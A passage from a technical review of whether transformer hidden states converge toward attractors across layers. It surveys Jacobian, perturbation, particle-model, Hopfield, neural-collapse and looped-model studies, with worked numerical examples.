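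The combined effect is more informative. Jaca and colleagues slightly displaced the starting vector of a single token and tracked the gap between the original and displaced states through the layers. The gap grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. They interpret the decrease as the model committing to a sharper prediction of the next token. The decrease would count as a return only if it took the gap below its initial size.

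In the level stretch, the gap was almost exactly proportional to the initial displacement, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. Proportionality would break down at the edge of a basin, so the displacements were too small to reveal one. They also don't test the activation plateaus, which are much larger. Such tests can't use arbitrarily small displacements, because below a certain size, rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic dominate the gap and it stops depending on the displacement.

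The same paper's claim of chaos rests mainly on generated text. Two slightly different runs usually produce the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their hidden states may even shrink. When one run produces a different token, the distance jumps. About 90 percent of the pairs followed this pattern. Each step of that comparison is a complete forward pass, so neither the shrinking nor the jump describes what happens from layer to layer.

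### All directions at once in larger models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the final tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They averaged the Jacobians at each layer and counted how many eigenvalues of the average had a magnitude above 1. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17 to 30 percent of the eigenvalues were above this threshold. In the last twelve layers, the eigenvalues spread out again.

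Of these measurements, this one comes closest to showing contraction in most directions. However, the Jacobians are non-normal, especially in the early and middle layers, so eigenvalues below 1 do not guarantee that a single pass shrinks the distance between two states.

Averaging Jacobians across contexts can also make a layer appear to contract distances when it expands them. Suppose a layer turns a gap of length 1 into (2, 0) in one context and (−2, 0) in another. The gap doubles in both contexts, but the average result is (0, 0). For any given direction, the average Jacobian can understate the average stretch but never overstate it. Ostrow and colleagues examined Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in four open models, and found that the singular values of average and individual Jacobians differed in all four.

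The calculation also ran each final token through the layer on its own, with no other tokens to attend to, so the resulting Jacobian leaves out any change in how the token draws on its context. Jaca and colleagues see a parallel between their results and these, but they found that gaps shrink in the last layers, where Llama's eigenvalues spread out again. The missing context may help explain this difference.

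Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers. To summarize the result, they divided each squared singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares pᵢ, and computed the effective rank

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

which equals k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama it was 6.7, and they conclude that of 4,096 input directions, "only about seven survive end-to-end". In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterward, so most of the concentration there is learned.

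A low effective rank can come from stretching a few directions as well as from shrinking the rest. If one singular value is 10,000 and the other 4,095 are all 1, the effective rank is about 1, yet no distance between states has shrunk. Two results suggest strong stretching in the trained layers. When the researchers removed the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian and kept its eigenvalues, the effective rank in Llama rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they scaled that part back up, the overall size of the product of the Jacobians increased by several orders of magnitude. The trained layers thus stretch a few directions much more than the rest, which does not by itself bring neighbouring states closer together.

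### Clouds of text passages that stretch

Instead of computing derivatives, one can follow a large population of states and fit an equation to its motion. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of passages of 50 tokens and recorded the last token's state after each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. They predict a state τ layers ahead with

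x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w,

where t is the layer number. The columns of R(t) are the main axes of the cloud of states at layer t. The equation expresses a state in those axes, multiplies each coordinate by the factor Λ by which the cloud has stretched along that axis, and places the result along the axes of the later layer. This part is the drift. The noise term w is whatever the drift fails to predict. It has an average of zero, a roughly normal distribution, and a variance of 0.64 e^(0.18(t + τ)) in each coordinate.

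Sarfati and colleagues report that the cloud stretches further with each layer. The standard deviation of the noise grows by about 9 percent per layer. In Llama 2 7B, where the exponent is 0.27 instead of 0.18, it grows by about 14 percent. In an untrained GPT-2, by contrast, states move along nearly parallel straight lines and keep their neighbours.

A layer can stretch the whole cloud of states while contracting the groups within it. Suppose one group has states at −1.1 and −0.9, and another has states at 0.9 and 1.1. If a layer moves them to −2.05, −1.95, 1.95 and 2.05, the cloud becomes about twice as wide while the distance within each group halves. The axes and stretching factors describe the whole cloud, so they would reflect the widening but not the contraction within groups.

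The noise term doesn't fill this gap, because the layers are deterministic. Its variance depends only on the layer being predicted, so a forecast for layer 20 is about as inaccurate from layer 19 as from layer 5. If neighbouring states were drifting apart at random, the shorter forecast should be much more accurate. The continuous version of the equation assumes that noise accumulates from layer to layer, but under its formula a single layer adds only about 16 percent of the variance found for one-layer forecasts. Much of the noise is therefore probably a mismatch between the fitted axes and individual states.

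The passages' states also stay close to a common path through the layers, even though the passages differ in meaning. Strings of random tokens cluster in a similar way nearby, so this clustering, which could look like an attractor, does not by itself show that inputs with related meanings converge. The researchers suggest that a passage's meaning lies in how it deviates from the common path. If so, most of the information needed to test whether paraphrases converge is in the part that the equation treats as noise.

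### Whether states move toward crowded regions

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, fitted a more flexible equation and tested one attractor picture directly. He followed one average path for each token in the vocabulary. For "dog", he took every position in 25,000 Wikipedia articles where the next token is "dog", such as "the" in "he walked the dog" and "her" in "she fed her dog", and averaged their hidden states at each layer. In Pythia-160M this gave 25,268 paths with 13 points each. He repeated the main tests on Pythia-410M.

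The equation has the form

z(ℓ + 1) = z(ℓ) + a(z(ℓ)) + noise,

where z is the average state reduced to 16 coordinates and the drift a depends on the layer and the current position. Quemy compared three versions of the drift. One is an affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Another adds the products of pairs of coordinates, which makes it quadratic. The third uses no formula and takes the average step of the 64 nearest states.

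The quadratic version beat the affine one at all 12 transitions between layers on tokens left out of the fitting, explaining a median of 83 percent of the variation in the steps against 69 percent. But most of this advantage comes from the reduction to 16 coordinates. Quemy built an artificial flow that is affine in all 768 coordinates, and the quadratic version still won, by 88 percent of its margin on the real data. With all 768 coordinates, about 3 percent of an average path's step is not affine, compared with 17 percent for individual states, so the evidence for a nonlinear flow comes mainly from the individual states.

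The fitted equation also contracts more than the model does. When Quemy ran the local version forward from the real starting positions of new tokens, drawing fresh noise at each step, the simulated cloud was only about half as wide as the real one in the middle layers. When each simulated token instead used one real token's deviations throughout, the cloud was 93 to 119 percent as wide as the real one, except after the final step. Real tokens evidently keep individual differences from layer to layer that the fitted drift does not capture. Contraction in a fitted map, including the contractive maps for groups of prompts, may therefore not reflect contraction in the model.

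Quemy tested a version of the attractor picture in which states move toward regions that are already crowded. He estimated the direction of increasing density around each token from its 48 nearest neighbours and computed its cosine with the token's actual step. He then subtracted the result for shuffled pairs, in which each step is matched with another token's density direction. The average difference was −0.008, and 48 percent of tokens moved toward denser regions, about the same as in the shuffled pairs. An artificial process in which states move toward higher density scored 0.90, so the method can detect such motion.

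A state can be moving toward an attractor and still fail this test if the whole cloud is moving. Take the rule x → 0.5x + 1 and a cloud of states centred on 10. A state at 12 moves to 7, toward the cloud's original centre, but a state at 8 moves to 5, away from it. Subtracting the average step of −4 leaves steps of −1 and +1, both toward the centre. Quemy also ran the test with this correction and still found no general tendency to move toward denser regions. Between 32 and 59 percent of tokens did so, depending on the layer. This is good evidence against the idea that the vocabulary as a whole gathers around its existing clusters.

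Attractors that have not yet gathered many states could still exist. For example, under the rule x → 1.5x − 0.5x³, a cloud of states centred on 0 is densest at the boundary between two basins. These states move away from the dense region toward the attractors at 1 and −1, so the test would wrongly count against attraction. The test could also miss basins smaller than the typical distance to the 48 nearest tokens. The average paths group contexts by their next word, which can combine texts with very different meanings, but the score was still only 0.05 without averaging.

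Another possibility is that states move downhill on a landscape unrelated to density. Quemy found that such a landscape can account for 55 to 96 percent of the motion explained by the quadratic drift, and rotation accounts for the rest. He has not identified the landscape, and moving downhill at one layer does not imply that the landscape has a minimum where states collect.

Tokens in crowded regions at one layer tend to be in crowded regions at the others. Lasting differences between tokens account for 79 to 87 percent of the variation in relative crowding, depending on the model and the texts. A cluster in a late layer may therefore have been there from the start, without any layer having drawn its members together. Tokens also tend to keep their rank across layers in how closely they align with the average direction of the cloud.

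### Comparing the measurements

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they hold different things fixed.

| Study | States followed | Distance | Directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | One displaced token | Raw | Tiny displacements, not chosen for meaning | Growth, level stretch, late decrease |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | One token without its context | Raw | All, using averaged Jacobians | Most eigenvalues below 1 in Llama's middle layers |
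| Sarfati and colleagues | Last tokens of unrelated passages | Raw | Main axes of the cloud | Cloud stretches with depth |
| Quemy | Average state before each vocabulary token | Raw, in 16 coordinates | Toward crowded regions | No general tendency |

All four use raw distances, which can grow just because the vectors get longer. The Pythia exponents are measured relative to that growth, and training still makes the layers more expansive by that measure. So the expansion finding doesn't depend entirely on the choice of scale.

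None of these studies measures stretching along the difference between two paraphrases, which is the direction that matters most for the attractor claim. Results for random directions can't replace that measurement. Suppose a layer shrinks gaps tenfold in 10 of 4,096 directions and enlarges them by 10 percent in the rest. A random displacement would grow by almost 10 percent, so an experimenter would see no contraction, even if paraphrases differed only in those 10 directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's findings suggest that layers respond differently to meaningful and random directions.

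For two prompts with the same number of tokens, one can measure contraction or expansion without a full Jacobian by dividing the distance between their complete arrays of hidden states after a layer by the distance before it. This ratio is the stretch along the difference between the two arrays, and it is exact even for large gaps. If only the last token's state is available, the ratio mixes two effects, because the gap after the layer depends both on the gap before it and on differences attention brings in from earlier tokens. Running the layer with the last token's state from one paraphrase and the earlier tokens' states from the other would help separate these effects. Paraphrases might converge because layers remove differences already present in the last token, or because attention adds similar content from both prompts, and only the first would be contraction toward a shared state.

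## What theory predicts about clustering with depth

Theorists have proposed several reasons why related inputs converge. Attention may draw vectors together because it averages them, or it may retrieve stored patterns as an associative memory does. Training may also push inputs that have the same next token toward the same final state. The theorems about attention are the most developed, but nearly all of them are about tokens within a single prompt, whereas the convergence described in the earlier sections is between separate prompts.

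### Tokens as particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a prompt as particles on a sphere. Every token is a vector of length 1, so only its direction can change, and depth becomes a continuous time t. Token i moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ), where aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ).

The attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens most similar to token i, so the sum is a weighted average of all the tokens. Pᵢ removes the part of that average that lies along xᵢ, which keeps token i on the sphere as it turns toward the average. The number β sets how selective attention is. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and at large β almost all the weight goes to the tokens closest to token i.

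If two tokens start at right angles and β = 0, the cosine ρ between them obeys dρ/dt = 1 − ρ², so ρ reaches 0.76 at t = 1, 0.96 at t = 2 and 0.995 at t = 3. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) states the general theorem that in three or more dimensions, all tokens converge to the same point for any β and almost any starting positions.

The proof uses an energy that rises as the tokens move and is highest when they all coincide. Tokens can stop moving in other arrangements, such as two tokens at opposite points of the sphere, but the slightest displacement makes those two merge. Almost no starting arrangement leads to one of these other resting states. Once all tokens coincide, the array of hidden states has rank 1, an outcome known as rank collapse.

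The theorem makes many assumptions that do not hold for a real transformer. The query, key and value matrices, which determine how strongly tokens attend to each other and what information they pass on, are all the identity, so every layer applies the same rule. The model has one attention head, no feed-forward blocks and unlimited depth, and each token attends to all the others, including later ones. Geshkovski and colleagues call this a toy model, though they report that clustering looks much the same in simulations with random matrices.

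They also ran one Wikipedia paragraph through a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, which reuses its weights from layer to layer, and plotted the cosines between the paragraph's tokens. More and more of the cosines approached 1 through the 24th layer, and still more did when the model ran for 48 layers. The plots agree with the theory, but they come from one prompt and have no baseline for anisotropy.

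### Clusters that last a long time

If the tokens of every prompt collapsed to a single point, a language model could not tell them apart. In the particle model, a large β delays this collapse. Tokens that start close together quickly merge into clusters, but the clusters barely attract each other. According to Rigollet, the clusters form in a time proportional to β and last for a time whose logarithm is proportional to β. If both constants of proportionality were 1, clusters at β = 10 would form by t = 10 and last until about t = 22,000. The closest two clusters then merge, and the next pair merges after another long wait. Mathematicians call such long-lived but temporary states metastable.

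A metastable cluster satisfies the weaker notion of finite-time contraction and may persist for more layers than any real network has. It is not an attractor in this model, because with enough depth it would merge with another cluster. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that states with several clusters can be attractors in a minimal model where no token attends to itself. This requires each token to resemble its own cluster more than any other by a margin that doesn't vanish as the number of dimensions grows. Attention between clusters then becomes exponentially weak.

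Rigollet shows that the equation above is a version of mean-shift clustering, an algorithm that moves each point toward higher density. Quemy looked for motion toward crowded regions and found none, but he measured density among average states for the whole vocabulary. The particle model predicts motion toward regions crowded with tokens from the same prompt, which he did not test.

How fast the tokens cluster depends on normalization. The simple equation normalizes each token after attention. GPT and Llama models normalize it before attention, and the vector itself can keep growing. A longer vector turns more slowly, as with the massive first-token state. When all pairs of tokens have the same cosine ρ, the gap 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) with normalization after attention and like 1/t² with normalization before it. Leaving out constants, the gap at t = 10 is about two billionths and one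 hundredth, respectively.

Sharper attention also prevents collapse in long prompts. Suppose a prompt has n tokens, every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.5, and β = γ log n. Rigollet shows that, for very large n, one attention step makes all the outputs point the same way if γ is below 2. Their pairwise cosine is 0.8 if γ is exactly 2 and stays at 0.5 if γ is above 2. Collapse therefore depends on the attention settings, and a trained model can avoid it.

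### Weights that change with depth

Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2024), in *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers*, drop the assumption that every layer is the same and let the query and key matrices vary with depth. They call a state in which all tokens coincide a consensus equilibrium. Their results still leave out feed-forward blocks.

| Attention | Value matrix | Starting positions | Result |
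|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens attend to all | Identity | All in one hemisphere | Tokens reach consensus |
| Each token attends only to itself and earlier ones | Identity | Almost any | All tokens move to the first token's position |
| Same, one head | Fixed and symmetric, with a single largest eigenvalue | All on one side of its main eigenvector's equator | Tokens reach consensus |
| Same, one head | Symmetric, changing with depth | All on one side at the start | Tokens come within some distance of consensus |

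In the last case, the remaining distance depends on how fast the main eigenvector moves. This is close to the weaker notion of attraction toward a moving path. In reported experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, tokens also approached consensus under more general conditions than the theorems cover.

Other work has found that changing weights can stop tokens from reaching the expected endpoints. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) compares a token to a ball on a hill. The ball rolls down one side if the hill is still, but can stay trapped near the middle if the hilltop moves back and forth fast enough. Tokens trapped this way form an interior cluster. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) shows that without an energy that always rises, self-attention can also produce recurring motion that never settles. It conjectures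 that metastable clusters may then form around cycles or chaotic sets.

### Training can pull the clusters apart

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds trained feed-forward blocks. The attention weights stay fixed, and the tokens receive a little random noise. Training minimizes a loss on the final state plus a penalty on large feed-forward weights.

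In the solution the tokens cluster early, stay clustered through the middle layers and can leave the cluster near the end. A push away from the cluster in an early layer would be wasted, because attention would pull the tokens back before they reached the output. It is cheaper to push late. For a network of depth T, the researchers prove that the distance from the clustered state, measured as an energy gap, is at most

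C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T − t))).

With C = 1, a = 0.5 and T = 40, the bound is 0.0001 at the midpoint and 0.37 two units before the end. A deeper network has a longer plateau, but the departure from it near the end takes the same number of layers. Simulations with 64 particles in two dimensions also showed this at depths of 40, 80 and 120.

This resembles the measured profile for translations, whose representations become more similar in early layers and often diverge before the output. But here the tokens of a single prompt cluster with each other. Isobe and colleagues optimize the weights for one starting distribution of tokens, so their model has no second, related input to compare. They mention that the late shifts reported in multilingual models resemble their result, but do not claim to explain them.

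### One prompt or several

The tokens within each prompt can converge to a point without the prompts getting any closer to each other. For example, suppose that on a circle, prompt A has tokens at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and prompt B has tokens at 50, 70 and 90. Under the simple equation, A's tokens all move to 20 degrees and B's to 70, so the average directions of the two prompts are still 50 degrees apart. The equation depends only on the angles between tokens, so B, which starts as A rotated by 50 degrees, stays rotated by 50 degrees at every depth.

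The equation also gives related prompts no way to attract each other, because a model processes them separately and no token in one attends to the other. A one-token prompt doesn't move at all, since its token can attend only to itself. If "cat" and "dolphin" were each a one-token prompt, as they might be in the study by Pandey and colleagues, the equation would predict no convergence between them.

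Some results do compare different inputs, but none of them involves the inputs' meaning. Geshkovski and colleagues show that the distance between the token distributions of two prompts is at most the starting distance times a factor that grows exponentially with depth. This limits how fast prompts can separate but doesn't imply that they approach each other. An earlier paper, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), finds that the prompt's starting tokens determine where the clusters form, so those locations are not stored in the weights.

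The theorems by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues have stranger consequences for pairs of prompts. In the second row of the table, all tokens move to the position of the first. Two prompts with the same start token would therefore end in the same state, whatever their content, while two paraphrases with different opening words would end in different states. In the third row, the first token attends only to itself, so repeatedly applying the value matrix turns it toward one of the two ends of the main eigenvector. All the prompts that the theorem covers therefore share two destinations, far too few for each meaning to have its own.

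Very long inputs can also end up with similar representations. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final states of a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated approach each other as the length grows. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that when any two inputs of equal length, related or not, are placed between the same two stretches of text, the difference between their outputs tends to zero as both stretches grow. This convergence comes from increasing length at a fixed depth.

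### Convergence between unrelated prompts before training

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, distinguish intra-sequence contraction (convergence among the tokens of one input) from inter-sequence contraction (convergence among different inputs). To study the second kind, they fed sequences of random vectors through 12-layer networks with random weights and compared the last token's final states. The average cosine similarity between sequences was 0.46 in the full network, 0.25 with only feed-forward blocks and about 0.0001 with only attention.

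The feed-forward blocks start the clustering because their activation function treats positive and negative numbers differently. ReLU, the simplest example, replaces negative numbers with zero. Two random vectors are perpendicular on average, but after ReLU neither has a negative coordinate, so they point partly the same way. In a simplified network without normalization or skip connections, the expected cosine between them is 1/π, or 0.32, after one block and approaches 1 as blocks are added. With tanh, which is symmetric, the expected cosine stays at 0.

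Attention then amplifies the shared direction, because averaging tokens raises the cosine here just as it does in mean pooling. After one simplified feed-forward block and an average over T tokens, the cosine is

T / (T + π − 1).

For 128 tokens this is 0.98, the value that the mean-pooling formula gives with c = π − 1.

This result concerns unrelated inputs. It explains how anisotropy could arise from the architecture, and it predicts that within-group and between-group distances shrink together. Related inputs would need some further cause to cluster more tightly than the rest. Li and colleagues report that the bias persists through training, but its strength varies by architecture. On random inputs, the small GPT-2-style networks predicted their most common next token in 2.6 to 6.75 percent of cases, while similar Llama-style networks did so in less than 0.1 percent.

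### Attention as memory retrieval

A different line of theory links attention directly to attractors. A Hopfield network stores patterns and, given a damaged copy of one, repeatedly updates it until it settles on the original. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) that a modern version with continuous values has the same update rule as attention. With stored patterns p₁, p₂ and so on, and a current state q, the update is

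q → Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(β q·pⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β q·pₖ).

Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), β is 10, and the state starts at (0.8, 0.6). The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first update moves the state to (0.88, 0.12). The second moves it to (0.9995, 0.0005), and further updates hardly change it. Each pattern has an attractor next to it. When the patterns are well separated, a single update usually brings the state very close to the right pattern, so one attention step corresponds to one retrieval.

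The correspondence holds for one step. In a Hopfield network, the result is an attractor because the patterns stay fixed and the same rule repeats. In a transformer, the patterns come from the tokens of the current prompt and change in every layer. The skip connection also keeps the old state, and each layer has its own query, key and value matrices. If the next layer's query matrix swapped the two coordinates, the state (0.88, 0.12) would act as (0.12, 0.88) and retrieve the other pattern.

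So the Hopfield result doesn't establish that a meaning has a stored attractor across layers. Even with the same matrices in every layer, the patterns available to the prompt "The opposite of hot is" would be its own tokens, and a paraphrase would have different ones. The result shows that attention can correct an error in one step when the right pattern is present. That fits the grid experiment on Llama, where a displaced last-token state returned and the undisturbed prompt may have been available to attention.

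### What predicting the next token requires

Training offers a simpler explanation for late convergence. The model scores each next token c with the dot product w(c)·h, where h is the final normalized hidden state and w(c) is the token's unembedding vector. Two final states h and h′ give the same probabilities if w(c)·(h − h′) is the same for every token c. "The opposite of hot is" and "He wore a coat because the wind was" have little in common, but both can continue with "cold". To the extent that the same next-token probabilities are correct for both, a well-trained model has to give them final states that differ only in ways that don't affect the output.

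This requirement is strict when there are many tokens. With two tokens whose vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the states (3, 5) and (3, −5) give identical scores, so the training objective doesn't favor bringing them together. A third token with vector (0, 1) would score 5 in the first state and −5 in the second, so the two states would give different predictions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 coordinates, so few directions, if any, have no effect on the scores.

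Some directions still have very little effect on the output, such as the dominant coordinates in GPT-2's last layer. Final states can also differ when predictions are confident. If the best token's logit is 10 higher than its only rival's, its probability is 99.995 percent, and a lead of 20 adds almost nothing. Equal outputs therefore don't require identical final states, and a theory of convergence has to explain why training would remove the remaining differences.

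### Neural collapse

The most developed theory of this kind is neural collapse, which researchers first observed in classifiers. In the ideal case, four things happen late in training. The final states of all examples in a class converge to the class average. The class averages become equally far apart, so three averages in a plane would be 120 degrees apart. The classifier's vector for each class points toward that class's average, and the classifier in effect assigns each example to the class with the nearest average. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) applies the definition to language models by treating each vocabulary token as a class. The class average for "cold" is the mean final state over all contexts in which "cold" comes next.

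Language models can't reach the ideal of complete collapse and equal spacing. The words "I would like a" may precede "room" in one text and "cup" in another. If nothing comes before them, both texts produce the same hidden state, which then belongs to two classes. Complete collapse would therefore force the averages for "room" and "cup" to coincide. Equal spacing is also impossible, since a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 769 equidistant points, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A realistic target is for contexts with similar next-token probabilities to have similar final states.

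Neural collapse partially occurs in language models. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examined hundreds of them and found that its properties emerge as models get larger and train longer. These properties also correlate with how well a model generalizes, even among models of the same scale. The paper notes that language models are undertrained by the standards of neural collapse theory and that some tokens are far more common than others.

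If the final states of a class collapsed, its inputs would have moved closer together, as the second claim requires. The layers would also have removed many of the differences between those inputs, so some displacements would shrink. But the inputs in a class would share only a next word, and their meanings could be unrelated. Neural collapse also describes one layer of a trained network, so it gives no reason to expect a state to remain unchanged if that layer acted on it again.

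### What this explains about the middle layers

The next-token account includes the usual explanation for why translations diverge in late layers: their outputs are in different languages. It may also explain part of the convergence that the index measures. Similar words tend to follow "cat" and "dolphin", which would make the representations of animal names more alike toward the output. But on this account alone, the index should peak at the last layer, and it peaks two to five layers earlier.

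Theory explains much less about why translations are most alike in the middle layers. Training constrains a middle layer only through how later layers use its output. One such use is attention, through which later tokens read the middle-layer states of earlier ones, and the word for "hot" has to supply much the same information in English and French. Sharing one representation would let the model reuse the same later computations for both languages. This explanation is plausible, but the loss doesn't require a shared representation, because a model could store the same information in different directions for each language and predict equally well.

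An experiment could separate the influence of meaning from that of the next word by comparing three kinds of pairs. Translations have the same meaning but different next words. For example, "The opposite of hot is" should be followed by "cold", and its French version by "froid". The prompts about "hot" and the coat have different meanings but the same next word. Pairs that share neither would be the baseline. The next-token account predicts that pairs with the same next word should converge late, but it makes no firm prediction for the middle layers. Doimo and colleagues' results for exam questions hint at a similar split between subject and answer.

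## Models that apply the same layers repeatedly

Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, allow the test of persistence that an ordinary transformer does not. They run one block of layers many times before producing the next token. If s(k) is the array of hidden states for all tokens after k iterations and x is the prompt, the update is

s(k + 1) = F(s(k), x).

The weights in F and the prompt x stay the same at every iteration, and the experimenter can choose how many to run. A fixed point is a state s* with F(s*, x) = s*, and cycles and basins also have their ordinary meanings.

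### Equilibrium models and path independence

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) reports that certain networks with repeated weights tend to approach a fixed point as the number of repetitions grows. Equilibrium models output that point and often compute it with an equation solver instead of repeating the block. A solver can also find an unstable fixed point, such as 0 in the cubic example from the first section.

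Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, asked whether such networks reach the same fixed point or cycle from every starting point. They call a network path independent on an input if it does so for that input. The rule x → 0.5x + 1 is path independent because it always leads to 2, but the cubic rule is not because it has two basins.

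Their test runs two inputs to their end states, then runs each input again from the other's end state. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new end states. On mazes larger than those in training, one network scored 0.32 and another 1.00. The researchers then used an optimizer to search for starting states that would lead to different end states. These starting states lowered the first network's score to 0.09 and its accuracy from 87 percent to 0, while the second network still scored 1.00 and solved every maze. As with other cosine scores, a baseline would help interpret these results, and the similarity between end states for different mazes could serve as one.

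### Following tokens through Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers embed the prompt, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the output. With 32 iterations, the average in training, a token passes through 132 layers. The hidden states start as random vectors, and the model feeds the embedded prompt back into the block at every iteration.

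The researchers ran 128 iterations and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one, which they used as an estimate of where the state would end up. They also plotted the paths of selected tokens along the main directions of variation. The states of many tokens settled, including those in the middle of the name "Goethe" in a trivia question. In a question about someone who "makes a 3 egg omelet", the state for "3" orbited instead. For "wrong", in a request for help with making a bomb, the state kept drifting in one direction, a pattern the researchers call a slider. Key parts of a question took longer to settle than other tokens, and three identical full stops in one text behaved differently.

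The researchers then restarted selected tokens from up to five random states, and the paths quickly reached the same fixed point or orbit. This is much closer to the definition of an attractor than anything an ordinary forward pass can provide, but the evidence consists of plots of a few tokens. Random vectors with 5,280 coordinates drawn this way also all have nearly the same length, so Anil and colleagues' swapped and optimized starts would be a harder test.

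Huginn's training also encourages this result. Each training pass starts from a new random state and lasts for a random number of iterations, so the model has to predict well wherever it starts. Anil and colleagues found that similar randomization made their networks more path independent.

### How often tokens settle

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies four looped models run for 128 iterations on 256 grade-school math problems. The last column of the table compares a loop with an ordinary model by how widely attention spreads over the tokens at each depth.

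| Model | Prompt fed back in | Typical iterations in training | Settles | Correlation with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | 32 | Yes | −0.24 |
| Retrofitted Llama | Yes | 32 | Yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Yes | 8 | Yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | No | 4 | No, keeps drifting | 0.47 |

They also classified the behavior of every token in the full test set and found that orbits occur but are rare. Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question), about 0.02 percent of tokens in Huginn did not settle. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, 0.14 percent did not settle, and about one question in 36 contained at least one such token.

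These percentages depend on a loose definition of settling. A token counts as settled if its state has a cosine of at least 0.95 with the final state in at least 90 percent of the iterations, so a token whose state keeps orbiting within 18 degrees of the final state would also count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact values vary with them, although non-settling tokens were rare under all the settings they tried.

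Other simple checks can also make a state appear to have converged when it is still moving. The distance to the state at iteration 128 falls to zero even if the state moves steadily in a straight line, because iteration 128 is the end of the run. Small steps don't prove convergence either. If a state moves by 1/k at iteration k, the step at iteration 128 is below 0.01, yet the state moves another 2.3 units by iteration 1,280. Similarly, Ouro's steps shrink to a low level even though it does not reach a fixed point.

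Tokens in one prompt settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses a relative change of 2 percent as its threshold for settling in Huginn and finds only a weak link between a token's position and when it settles (a rank correlation of 0.14). A later token can settle before the earlier tokens it attends to. Its state is then only approximately settled, because those earlier tokens may still be changing, so a strict test has to wait until every token's state has settled.

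The state can also keep changing within a block after the loop has settled. Suppose the block has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 1. Starting from 2, the state after each layer is 1, 2, 1, 2. The complete block leaves 2 unchanged, but each layer changes the state. Blayney and colleagues prove that once a block reaches a fixed point, the state after each of its layers is also the same on every pass, and they found that these states often differ from layer to layer. Comparing consecutive layers would then miss the fixed point.

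### What makes a loop settle

Blayney and colleagues also looped 12-layer blocks with random weights. When they fed the input back in at every iteration, the states settled under most arrangements of normalization. Without this repeated input, no arrangement was stable. One looked stable by cosine similarity, but only because the vectors kept growing, so each update barely changed their direction. Since an untrained block can have a fixed point, a fixed point alone is not evidence of learned meaning.

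For models that don't normalize the residual stream itself, the researchers write the update as

s(k + 1) = A s(k) + B e + R,

where e is the embedded prompt, A and B are matrices, and R is the nonlinear part. If R is left out, the state settles when every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in magnitude. The largest was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three ordinary models that other researchers had retrained to loop. Without the prompt fed back in, A leaves the state unchanged and its eigenvalues are all exactly 1.

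The nonlinear part, R, can still make the iteration unstable. In one dimension, if A is 0.5 and R adds 0.8 times any small displacement, the displacement grows by a factor of 1.3 per iteration. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) similarly argues that such eigenvalue conditions constrain stability but do not determine how the computation proceeds.

A controlled experiment supports the view that A is important. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which A was a single number, using at most 16 iterations. With A set to 1, the states kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the trained depth. With A at 0.25, both remained stable up to 128 iterations.

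A stable end state isn't necessarily useful. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers. When they normalized the state after adding each update, it stayed bounded and settled, but the answers became wrong. When they normalized only inside the update, the state drifted far away and accuracy eventually collapsed too. Their update rule does not feed the problem back in, so the settled states may have lost the numbers to be added.

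Yang and colleagues then added a training penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the whole block's Jacobian. Eigenvalues are the right quantity to penalize because the model applies the same block repeatedly. With the penalty, accuracy on grade-school math problems after eight iterations was 8.26 percent below its peak, compared with 20.47 percent for the original Ouro.

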